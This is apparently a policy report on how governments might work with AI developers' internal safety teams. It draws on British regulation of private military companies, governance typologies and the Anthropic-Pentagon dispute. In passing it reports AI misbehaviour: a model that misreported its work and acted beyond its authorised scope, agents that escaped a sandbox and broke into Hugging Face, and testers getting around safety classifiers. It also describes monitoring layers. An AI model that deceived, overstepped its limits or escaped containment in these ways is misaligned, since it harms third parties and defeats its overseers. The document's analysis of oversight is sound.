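# How governments should engage the internal safety functions of AI developers

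## What is an AI developer's internal safety function, and why would a government work with it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each employs people who try to find out what harm a new model could do, put limits on the model, and advise the company on whether to release it. A developer's internal safety function consists of these people, the procedures they follow and the decisions they have the authority to make.

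The function is private, staffed by employees who apply company policy. But a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or that breaks into another firm's computers on its own, harms people who never dealt with the developer. Governments therefore have a reason to care how well the function works. They also have a reason to ask whether they can use it, since much of the knowledge about these risks comes from it.

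### The parts of the function

Most of the work refers back to the developer's safety framework, its own written rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's version, which the company can change, is called the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) describes it as an internal policy that sets the company's precautions according to the risks a model presents. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it first published the framework in December 2023, well before its models came near the capabilities it covers, as a guide for spotting progress and planning a response. The framework grades how dangerous a capability is, and the two grades that matter here are High and, above it, Critical.

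Capability testers measure whether a model could do serious harm if someone asked it to. At OpenAI, the Preparedness Team did this work. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes the team as tracking what models can do in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developer and users want when nobody is trying to misuse it. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A weak model that lies about its work is misaligned but not very dangerous, while a strong, obedient one could be very dangerous if a criminal used it.

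Security staff guard the trained model against theft. They also build sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to isolate a model from the outside world during testing. Misuse-policy staff decide what users may do with a released model and how to handle accounts that look suspicious.

None of these groups decides on a release. At OpenAI, they send their findings to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, which makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee sits above management. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

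Another part would be internal audit, a unit that checks whether a company's risk controls work and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. Banks and listed companies have had such units for decades, but among AI developers internal audit is still mostly a proposal. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that developers commission outside tests of particular models and hold security certificates, but saw little evidence that anyone checks the governance of the whole company or its compliance with its own safety framework.

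### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages that the company's models pass through. Staff train and test a model in sandboxes during the research stage, employees use it for practical work during internal deployment, and customers get access to it in external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

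During training nobody yet knows how well the model behaves, so OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Much of the evidence at this stage comes from teams of OpenAI's strongest models, which attack the company's defences by trying to reach the internet, break out of their security boundaries, or contact other AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that they should be isolated from. The rest comes from monitoring the training runs. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how probes first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the full transcript and decide whether to call a human.

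Before employees can use the model, it must pass an alignment evaluation. OpenAI called this evaluation "blocking" in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, meaning that a model that fails it goes no further. This checkpoint is easy to overlook because public debate concentrates on release. But OpenAI noted the same month that a model's unauthorised actions can cause harm during internal development as well as after release.

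The last stage needs the widest range of evidence. Capability testers compare the model with the thresholds in the framework, while internal and external testers try to "jailbreak" it, or talk it out of its restrictions. OpenAI publishes a summary, known as a system card, when it releases the model. The capability tests are not always conclusive. In August 2026, test results and expert opinion led OpenAI to conclude only that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI treated that doubt as a reason to act, and by 1 September Fortune was reporting that Astra would be the first model OpenAI released at the Critical level, with restricted access.

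The evidence passes up through the company, and people at each higher level can set it aside. In the process Caputo described in 2024, the Preparedness Team reported to the Safety Advisory Group and could fast-track urgent findings to its chair. The group decided whether to refer a case to leadership and the board. Leadership chose what to do, and the board could veto that choice. If the testers found a risk that the advisory group didn't think was real, the group could recommend doing nothing.

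OpenAI has since revised the framework, but the order of authority appears unchanged. AiNews, summarising a revised version, reported that the advisory group can recommend release, ask for stronger protections or delay a rollout, and that leadership keeps the final decision. OpenAI's own account of November 2026 is less specific than either description. It says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, but not how often this happens.

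### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In late September 2026 this process stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was scrapping the release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported OpenAI's confirmation the same day.

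Most of what OpenAI said came from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, in an interview with the Journal for a story that Mint reprinted as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up at the first difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. The company also said this model was not among those whose training it had paused the week before, after an agent got past its internet restrictions.

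Other details come from the Journal's reporting, not from a named official. The newspaper wrote that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, that the launch had been days or weeks away, and that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help. It also judged the decision to be a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* credited the account to the Journal and noted that OpenAI had not immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

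OpenAI and the press also differ on what happened to the model. The Journal used the word "scrapping", but OpenAI's November account lists GPT-6.1 Astra among models the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which sounds more like a delay. By then, OpenAI had already released a successor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, nearly two months after the September decision.

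The episode is decent evidence that internal tests can stop a launch even when the timing is awkward, since OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the next day. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI made the decision. The Journal reported that "the company" decided, without mentioning the advisory group or the board committee, and gave no test scores or pass mark. Readers cannot tell whether the safety staff prevailed over executives who wanted to launch or whether everybody agreed from the start.

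They may well have agreed. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both a safety problem and a bad product to sell to businesses, so the commercial choice and the cautious choice were probably closer here than they will sometimes be. A model that customers love and only the capability testers worry about would be a harder test.

### What the safety function has that a government lacks

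The most obvious reason for a government to work with a developer's internal safety function is to get evidence. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers cannot assess the risks of models that developers use internally, because they know too little about what those models can do, what tasks they perform and how closely anyone watches them. Recent incidents support this. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the publicly known incidents of this kind involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release, according to the Journal story that Mint carried. A government that examined only products on the market would have had no reason to look at those models.

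A government would also work with an internal safety function for its skill, which is hard to separate from its access. Gomez and colleagues point out that auditing a model's behaviour takes scarce specialists, dedicated test infrastructure and secure access to the material the developer built it from. A ministry with a good budget can hire some of the specialists, but it cannot buy that access.

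The safety function is also likely to detect trouble first. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. That would have left ample time to warn Hugging Face. The result deserves some caution, because OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew what had happened. A live case from September is more persuasive. When a model in training reached the internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But these alerts go to OpenAI's staff, so anyone else depends on the company to pass the warning on in time, either by choice or because a rule requires it.

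### Why a government cannot simply rely on it

The developer chooses and pays its safety staff. Caputo found that under OpenAI's 2024 arrangement, the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members and chair after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and the framework protected neither the group nor the Preparedness Team from removal. The board could veto the chief executive, but it relied for information on groups that the chief executive controlled. Caputo draws on independent public agencies such as the US Federal Reserve to propose board approval of appointments, protection against removal, and funding that does not depend on the company's growth. He concedes that these changes would slow the company down, and he thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

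A developer can also reorganise the function. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness Team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can do little to check which account is right, and an official who had come to depend on the team would have learned of the dispute from a newspaper.

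A developer can also change its rules. The day after that article, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework just as Astra approached the Critical cyber threshold. A revision after a serious incident may well make the rules stricter, and OpenAI was at the time adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. But the company that bears such costs also decides how much protection is enough.

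Leadership can also overrule advice. One public example from OpenAI is only suggestive, because it involves outside advisers rather than safety staff. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* relays press reports, based on unnamed sources, that the company's council of wellbeing advisers was unanimously and furiously opposed when OpenAI said in January that it was pressing ahead with the chatbot. OpenAI later shelved it indefinitely, saying it first wanted long-term research on the effects of such chats.

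Pay and hierarchy aside, a safety function can fail even when everyone in it is trying hard. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

### Four things a government may want

"Working with" a safety function can mean several things, and an arrangement that delivers one of them may do nothing for the others.

Information means what the developer knows and officials do not, such as test results, incidents and plans for the next model. Technical help means skilled work or access that lets officials do something they could not do alone. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found ways around the classifiers and that the companies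 used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

Restraint means a developer holds back from something it would otherwise do, for instance by delaying or narrowing a release. Accountability means the developer has to answer for its safety decisions to someone who can demand reasons and impose consequences.

A launch in June 2026 shows that a government can get information and some restraint from a company without making it accountable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) records that the company previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the US government and then, at the government's request, began with a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with officials. The government got this by asking, and granting a request does not oblige a company to answer to anyone. The company showed restraint again with GPT-6.1 Astra, this time on its own account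 of its own tests, and the person who explained it was speaking to a newspaper.

The four can also conflict. Safety staff may write less down, or share less of it, if their reports are used as evidence against their employer. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish only summaries of how they use models internally and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties through secure channels. They accept that developers would still face the risk that a regulator will find the practices concerning.

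## How do states respond to private firms that do public work?

Governments dealt with private companies whose work affected public safety long before AI, and private military companies are a useful example. They sell training, logistics, guarding and occasionally combat, services that states once left largely to their own armed forces. Such a company knows more about its work than the officials concerned about it, and its mistakes can kill people who are not its clients. Britain took most of a decade to decide how to treat these companies, and its governments considered nearly every available option in that time.

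### Six responses

A state can suppress a private firm that does public work, tolerate it, contract with it, license it, share rule-making with it, or absorb it. States often combine these responses.

Suppression means forbidding the activity or closing down the firm. Iraq and Afghanistan passed laws that restricted or banned private military groups, according to *The Need for Regulation of Private Military Security Companies*, which the campaign group War on Want submitted as evidence to a British parliamentary committee in 2009. A state that bans such firms loses the work they did for it, so a ban is easiest where the state's own people can take over.

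Under toleration, a firm operates under ordinary law, without special rules or oversight. Britain was in this position in July 2002, when a defence minister told Parliament that no licensing regime covered the military services of companies operating from the country (Hansard, 2002). Toleration does not necessarily mean approval, because the government may still be deciding how to respond.

In contracting, a state obtains work, access or restraint from a firm by agreement, paid or unpaid. The United States relied on it heavily in its wars after 2001. Wulf, in *Tendencies to Rearrange, Dismantle, Damage, and Destroy the Monopoly*, writes that private military contractors may have outnumbered regular American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007. The US government could not always tell who was working for it. Tzifakis (2012), in *Contracting out to Private Military and Security Companies*,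 describes large American companies passing contracts to subsidiaries, which passed them to firms in other countries, sometimes through five tiers. He advises states not to contract out "inherently governmental functions", though he admits that the term is vague and that each state will define it differently. He also warns against letting suppliers determine the demand for their own services, as a ministry would if it asked an AI developer which safety tests to buy.

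Under a licensing system, a firm needs the state's permission to operate, and the state can withdraw it. The Netherlands licenses brothels. *Indirect moral governance in prostitution policy* (Euchner and Zeegers) describes how Dutch officials wanted brothel managers to become professional employers who followed the rules and made sure that others did. Some managers failed to check carefully whether women in their businesses had been trafficked, and officials stopped trusting them. The state had asked people to watch for abuses in the trade they made their living from, and a government that relies on a developer's safety staff does something similar.

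In co-regulation, a firm or industry writes or administers the detailed rules, and the state approves, backs or enforces them. Britain chose a light version for its military companies in 2010, after eight years of postponing or rejecting the alternatives.

Absorption makes a private body's people or assets part of the state. Wulf gives the example of Afghan warlords who had used force without the state's permission. They set themselves up as private military companies and sold their services to the NATO-led force and the government in Kabul, and some later joined the government. Because a firm's relationship with the state can change in this way, a label for it may not stay accurate for long.

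### The 2002 Green Paper

In February 2002 the British government published a Green Paper (a document that sets out ideas for consultation before ministers settle on a policy) on private military companies. RUSI's *Regulating private military companies* notes that it came almost four years after the "Arms to Africa" affair, a scandal over a British company's arms shipments to Sierra Leone that had prompted calls for such a paper.

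In his foreword to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Private Military Companies* (2002), the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, expected demand for the companies to grow and thought that a reputable industry might help the United Nations respond faster to crises. He wrote that licensing was worth considering partly because it could separate reputable firms from disreputable ones.

The paper's six options ranged from a ban on military activity abroad, through licensing or registration modelled on arms export controls, to a voluntary code of conduct. Straw said he was not proposing a policy. But Sustainable Security's *From Sandline to Bottom line* (2017) reads the paper as clearly favouring licensing over self-regulation, and the officials' doubts about a voluntary code support that reading. In passages quoted by War on Want, they wrote that an industry association could not be sure what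 was happening abroad and would find it awkward to discipline its important members. They also wrote that a code would not stop a British company from fighting for a cause hostile to British interests.

Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee also dismissed self-regulation as insufficient. It wanted a complete ban on combat by private military companies, a register of them, and a licence for each contract. Lilly (2002), in *Regulating Private Military Companies*, thought that no single option was likely to be adequate because the companies did so many different things, and proposed matching the response to the activity. For example, a company that cooks meals for soldiers and also fights rebels may need no special rules for the cooking and very strict ones for the fighting. This approach is easy to apply in other fields.

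A weakness of licensing was that military work in distant and unstable places would be difficult to regulate, as the government conceded in the Green Paper (RFE/RL, 2002). A year earlier, *Regulating Private Military Companies* (Beyani and Lilly, 2001) had set out what a workable system would need, including a law that covered acts committed abroad and a regulator that could withdraw licences or seize assets.

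By August 2003, ministers had put off regulation in favour of more consultation (O'Brien 2003, *Private Military Companies*). The government made no firm proposal until April 2009, when the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Public consultation on private military companies* proposed a code of conduct that the government would agree with the industry and monitor. Officials had doubted this option seven years before. The government would also buy only from companies that showed high standards, and would press for similar standards abroad. The plan ruled out government licensing, according to *Corporate mercenaries*, a page by the Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT).

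Officials' stated reason for opposing licensing in 2009 was that it would be hard to enforce in remote places, according to a news report reposted by the blog Feral Jundi. That objection is fair, but it also applies to a voluntary code, because a trade association would find it no easier than a regulator to observe what firms do on a road outside Baghdad. In 2002 the officials' predecessors had used the difficulty of knowing what firms did abroad as an argument against self-regulation.

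The government's position had changed more than the argument had. By 2009 British forces were working alongside these companies, and War on Want reports that the foreign secretary, David Miliband, described the industry as "essential" to future operations abroad. A government that depends on a firm is less willing to impose rules that might drive the firm away. The Green Paper had anticipated something like this, arguing in a passage that Sustainable Security reproduces that regulating the companies would be safer while they were still "a comparatively minor phenomenon".

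A new government confirmed the choice in September 2010, in a ministerial statement that set out a voluntary code run through a trade association and monitored by the government (Hansard, 2010). Ministers would write the agreed standards into all government contracts with the companies, review the policy after two years, and reconsider the alternatives if standards had not risen. In June 2011 they appointed ADS, a trade body for the aerospace, defence and security industries, as their partner, and ADS set up a group for the companies (Parallel Parliament, 2011). A later ministerial statement by the UK Government describes an outside check added to the scheme, in which independent auditors could test companies against PSC1, a standard for security companies working on land in dangerous places abroad. A security trade association developed PSC1 with money from the US Department of Defense,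 and British officials, companies and civil society groups took part in the drafting.

The ban and the licence were dropped, and the voluntary code survived in a stronger form than the one officials had criticised in 2002. War on Want had called self-regulation the worst option because companies could ignore a voluntary code. That criticism applies most to companies with no government customers. A company that wants British contracts has a good reason to comply, but loses that reason if it finds other buyers.

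White, writing on the British system, finds that states' responses range from prohibition through licensing to voluntary self-regulation. De Nevers notes that light regulation is odd here, since one would expect stricter rules for work that can kill people than for most other industries. She finds that the industry grew faster than governments' efforts to control it. Percy blames a habit of "regulating the last war", in which states respond to the previous scandal and neglect where the industry is heading, for example into counter-piracy work and support for humanitarian aid.

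### What the typologies sort by

The six responses describe what a state does, but they don't explain why it chose one over another or what will happen if the firm stops cooperating. Political scientists have tried to answer such questions with several typologies, each of which starts from a different question.

In *Private Actors and the State*, Knill and Lehmkuhl (2002) distinguish four types of governance, based on whether public and private actors each have high or low governance capacity. They use the term to mean the ability to define a public good, such as a safe internet, and to shape how people provide it.

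| | Low public capacity | High public capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Low private capacity** | Interfering regulation: the state can obstruct harmful activity but cannot solve the problem | Interventionist regulation: the state decides what to provide and imposes it |
| **High private capacity** | Private self-regulation: the state can endorse or mediate but cannot take over | Regulated self-regulation: private bodies share the work and the state can step in if they fail |

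In both types in the bottom row, private bodies do much of the governing, but the types differ in what the state can do when those bodies fail. Knill and Lehmkuhl's example of regulated self-regulation is ICANN, the private non-profit organisation that has managed internet domain names since 1998. ICANN wrote its own rules and settled disputes under them. But when Knill and Lehmkuhl wrote, it worked under US government contracts that came up for renewal every year, and the government still held final authority over some of the main servers.

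Capacity in this scheme depends on more than expertise. Knill and Lehmkuhl argue that private actors govern well when they all want the same solution, and badly when each would gain by leaving the effort to others, as with pollution. AI safety testing may well be similar, since a developer that delays a launch bears the loss while its rivals share the benefit of a safer industry. If so, an industry with excellent testers could still have little capacity to govern itself.

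Steurer (2013), in *Disentangling governance*, examines who regulates and how. He criticises Knill and Lehmkuhl, among others, for dividing actors into state and non-state, which puts a chemical company and an environmental charity in the same category. He instead separates government, business and civil society, which can each regulate alone or join in four combinations, making seven types of regulation. Under this scheme, Britain's code for military companies is public co-regulation, because government and business share it. The PSC1 standard looks more like tripartite co-regulation, since civil society groups helped to draft it.

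Steurer also distinguishes self-regulation by a whole industry from self-regulation by a single firm, and a developer's safety framework is the second kind. He counts voluntary rules as self-regulation only if they restrain the firm in the public interest, and otherwise as ordinary management. This condition is hard to apply to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because the cautious choice was probably close to what the company would have done for commercial reasons alone.

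He writes that self-regulation that looks like a company's own initiative is usually an attempt to soften or prevent regulation by somebody else. Scholars say that firms act "in the shadow of hierarchy" when governments threaten to legislate unless the firms meet certain goals. PVC manufacturers in Europe, for example, set up a voluntary agreement in response to threats of environmental legislation.

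The typologies described so far barely cover how a government controls a body that helps it govern. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In delegation, the government has hard, "contractual" control over an agent, much as an employer has over a contractor. In orchestration, the government enlists a willing body that shares its goal but that it cannot command. Euchner and Zeegers, who build on this work, list the tools an orchestrator still has, such as money, persuasion and negotiation. A government that delegates can threaten to take away the agent's authority.

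Britain combined two approaches to its private military companies. It enlisted a trade body that was willing to develop standards, which is close to orchestration, and it wrote those standards into its own contracts, where it could enforce them.

The control that makes delegation look like the safer choice may also prevent a helper from developing the competence that made it useful, if the government supervises too tightly. Euchner and Zeegers describe this problem, which Abbott and other scholars call the "governor's dilemma." For example, safety researchers who may investigate only what a contract specifies could miss a risk that nobody had thought of when the contract was written.

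A drawback of orchestration is that it can help a government avoid responsibility for what it requests. *Indirect Governance at War*, an article that applies the distinction to states that support foreign rebels, argues that orchestration offers a sponsor "plausible deniability". Similarly, if a government informally asks a developer to delay a model and the delay proves costly, officials could say that the company decided.

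Euchner and Zeegers ask how far the regulator trusts a private body and what that body can do. They expect regulators to control trusted bodies through encouragement and distrusted ones through punishment. They also expect a body's operational capacity to determine how much authority it gets. A body with wide reach helps the state govern others, as when the Swedish government enlists taxi drivers and hotel managers to spot people who buy sex. A body with little reach mostly governs itself, which they call "quasi-intermediation" because nobody stands between the state and the target of the rule.

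In this scheme, trust is the regulator's perception, which can be wrong. Euchner and Zeegers link trust to reputation and familiarity, and a large AI company can gain both without being especially safe.

### Where armed groups stop resembling companies

Militias pose a harder problem because they have their own guns and may turn them on the state. Staniland (2015), in *Militias, Ideology, and the State*, sets out four strategies that governments follow: suppressing a militia, containing it within limits they can tolerate, colluding with it, or incorporating it into the state. Drawing on India and Pakistan, he argues that a regime's ideology shapes how it perceives these groups and therefore which strategy it chooses.

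Some of this applies to companies. Two governments facing the same developer might well choose differently because one sees a national champion and the other sees a corporation with too much power. Research on militias may also be relevant. *The Puzzle of Militia Containment in Civil War* asks why governments limit the strength of militias fighting on their side, even when this somewhat weakens the war effort. It proposes that the government and the militia are bargaining over who will have more power later. A government that relied on one AI developer for its defences might worry about that developer in the same way.

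But companies differ from militias in their legal standing. A company exists because a state registered it, and its property and contracts depend on the state's courts. The state can usually stop a company by letter, but may need an army to stop a militia. A company can also sue the government and win. Collusion with a militia tends to be tacit and outside the law, whereas a contract with a company gives both sides enforceable rights. Staniland's four strategies have no obvious place for licences or audits, which states routinely use to deal with firms.

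Territory causes a similar problem. In Staniland's earlier *States, Insurgents, and Wartime Political Orders* (2012), the relationship between a state and a rebel group depends on how much they cooperate and who controls which land. AI developers don't control land in that sense. Their power comes from their knowledge and the computers they run. A developer that dislikes a government's rules can also try to move some of its work abroad, which a militia based in one valley cannot easily do.

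All the typologies here treat the private body as a single actor, but an internal safety function is one part of a company. It cannot sign a contract or hold a licence in its own name, and the company can reorganise it. A measure aimed at the company may therefore strengthen or weaken the safety staff. For instance, a heavy fine for a badly tested model might lead managers to give the testers more money, or to keep their findings out of written records.

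### One arrangement under two typologies

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, and how to classify this arrangement depends heavily on the typology used. In Knill and Lehmkuhl's typology, private capacity is high, at least for this one company and its own model, because OpenAI had the testers, the model and the power to decide who could use it. Public capacity is harder to judge from the request alone, because it depends on whether officials could have imposed the limits if OpenAI had refused. The launch was regulated self-regulation if they could have, and private self-regulation with the government in a supporting role if they could only have asked again.

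Euchner and Zeegers's scheme gives a different result. The government's control was soft because it made a request with no known penalty attached. OpenAI was governing itself because it restricted only its own release. The scheme therefore classifies the arrangement as quasi-intermediation via orchestration, a category meant for private bodies that the regulator trusts but that have low capacity, whereas the previous scheme gives OpenAI high capacity.

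The contradiction arises mostly because the two papers use the same word for different things. Knill and Lehmkuhl mean control over the thing that needs governing, which OpenAI has plenty of. Euchner and Zeegers mean access to other people whom the state wants to govern, and OpenAI has no authority over its rivals. Their scheme also fits a developer badly because they expect regulators to give capable and trusted bodies authority over others, and few people would want one AI company to police its competitors, however good its testers are.

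Soft control also doesn't prove that the regulator trusted the company. A government that has no legal power to order a firm to act will make a polite request whether or not it trusts the firm. Knill and Lehmkuhl's question is the better guide here, because it concerns the government's powers if the company refuses. Euchner and Zeegers's question becomes more useful once the government has a real choice between asking and ordering, since officials then need to know whether their trust is justified.

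For a government dealing with a safety function, then, the six general responses need some adjustment to fit a team inside a company. Proposals for "soft nationalization" arrange measures of this kind along a spectrum of growing state control, though it is not obvious that they form a single scale. The main options are:

- leave the safety function alone and rely on ordinary law and the developer's own interests
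- override the developer's safety decisions, or punish it for them
- obtain information, technical help or restraint through voluntary agreements and contracts
- require the developer by law to regulate itself, for instance by holding it to rules that it wrote and the state approved
- supervise its safety work continuously, through officials who can demand non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it
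- give safety staff public duties while the company still employs them, such as certifying compliance on a regulator's behalf
- put outside evaluators between the government and the developer to check the work independently

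## What happens when a government overrides or punishes a developer's safety decisions?

A government overrides a developer when it replaces the company's judgement about a risk with its own. Officials may want fewer limits than the company thinks necessary, or more caution than it thinks the evidence calls for. The US government did both to Anthropic in the first half of 2026, first over the military use of its Claude models and then over the release of Claude Fable 5.

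### The contract and the two limits

Most of the public record of the military dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The facts Judge Rita Lin set out in it were largely undisputed. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had its own version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. Military users could use it in offensive cyber operations, for instance, but they had to agree not to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without human involvement.

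The Department did not object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform, officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two limits. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, required a similar clause in all the Department's AI contracts.

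Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Department. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. He objected to surveillance partly on the grounds that the law had fallen behind what AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would leave a gap. Safety functions exist to provide judgements like these, though Lin's account does not show what Anthropic's safety staff had advised. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values, a reason that officials can accept or reject but cannot test as they could a claim about reliability.

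### From threat to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told him the Department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off unless it accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said the Department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act.

Congress passed that Act in 1950 so that presidents could direct private industry towards national defence, for example by making companies fill government orders first. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make AI developers report the results of safety tests, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. Hegseth threatened to go much further by declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the limits. It is uncertain whether the Act allows this, and the threat was never tested. Trump had still not invoked the Act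 in July, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

A supply chain designation keeps a product out of government systems, whereas the Defense Production Act would have forced Anthropic to hand over its product. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since Anthropic could hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military work. On 4 March the company received formal notices under two statutes. No American company had publicly received this designation before, according to CGTN (2026).

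The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, allows much less than Hegseth had announced. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, but not from other agencies or from contractors' unrelated work. He must first decide in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and he must notify Congress. The statute applies only to the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert the system. The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law on federal purchasing. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that it covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology.

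### Two courts, two answers

On 9 March Anthropic challenged one notice in Lin's court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

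On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But by then the government no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Department has deployed it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic, largely because the company had criticized them in public. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had no real basis for expecting the sabotage that § 3252 describes. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say that they were "very close" on contract language.

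On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" in § 4713 broadly enough to cover a supplier that openly builds limits into its product, even without bad intentions. According to the ruling, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". PJ Media reports that the court had evidence that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing its contract terms and not for campaigning on AI safety.

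Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The rulings are more compatible than they first appear. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the statute she applied requires a hostile adversary. The two courts' descriptions of Claude are also compatible. Lin found that the two military limits were purely contractual, and a contract cannot stop an officer from typing a forbidden request. The majority could still reasonably worry that a model trained to be cautious might refuse that request. The retaliation findings are harder to reconcile, because the two courts looked at much the same events and drew opposite conclusions about why the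 government had acted.

For now the Department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling does not stop other agencies from buying it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case. The prediction rests on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is weak evidence for a forecast.

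### Who should decide on military use?

Voters can remove a president who misuses an AI model, but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), making the government's case, argues that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but cannot fairly expect to embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations.

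Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a wider role in operations. Still, a commander under attack would understandably not want to wait for a software company to grant an exception.

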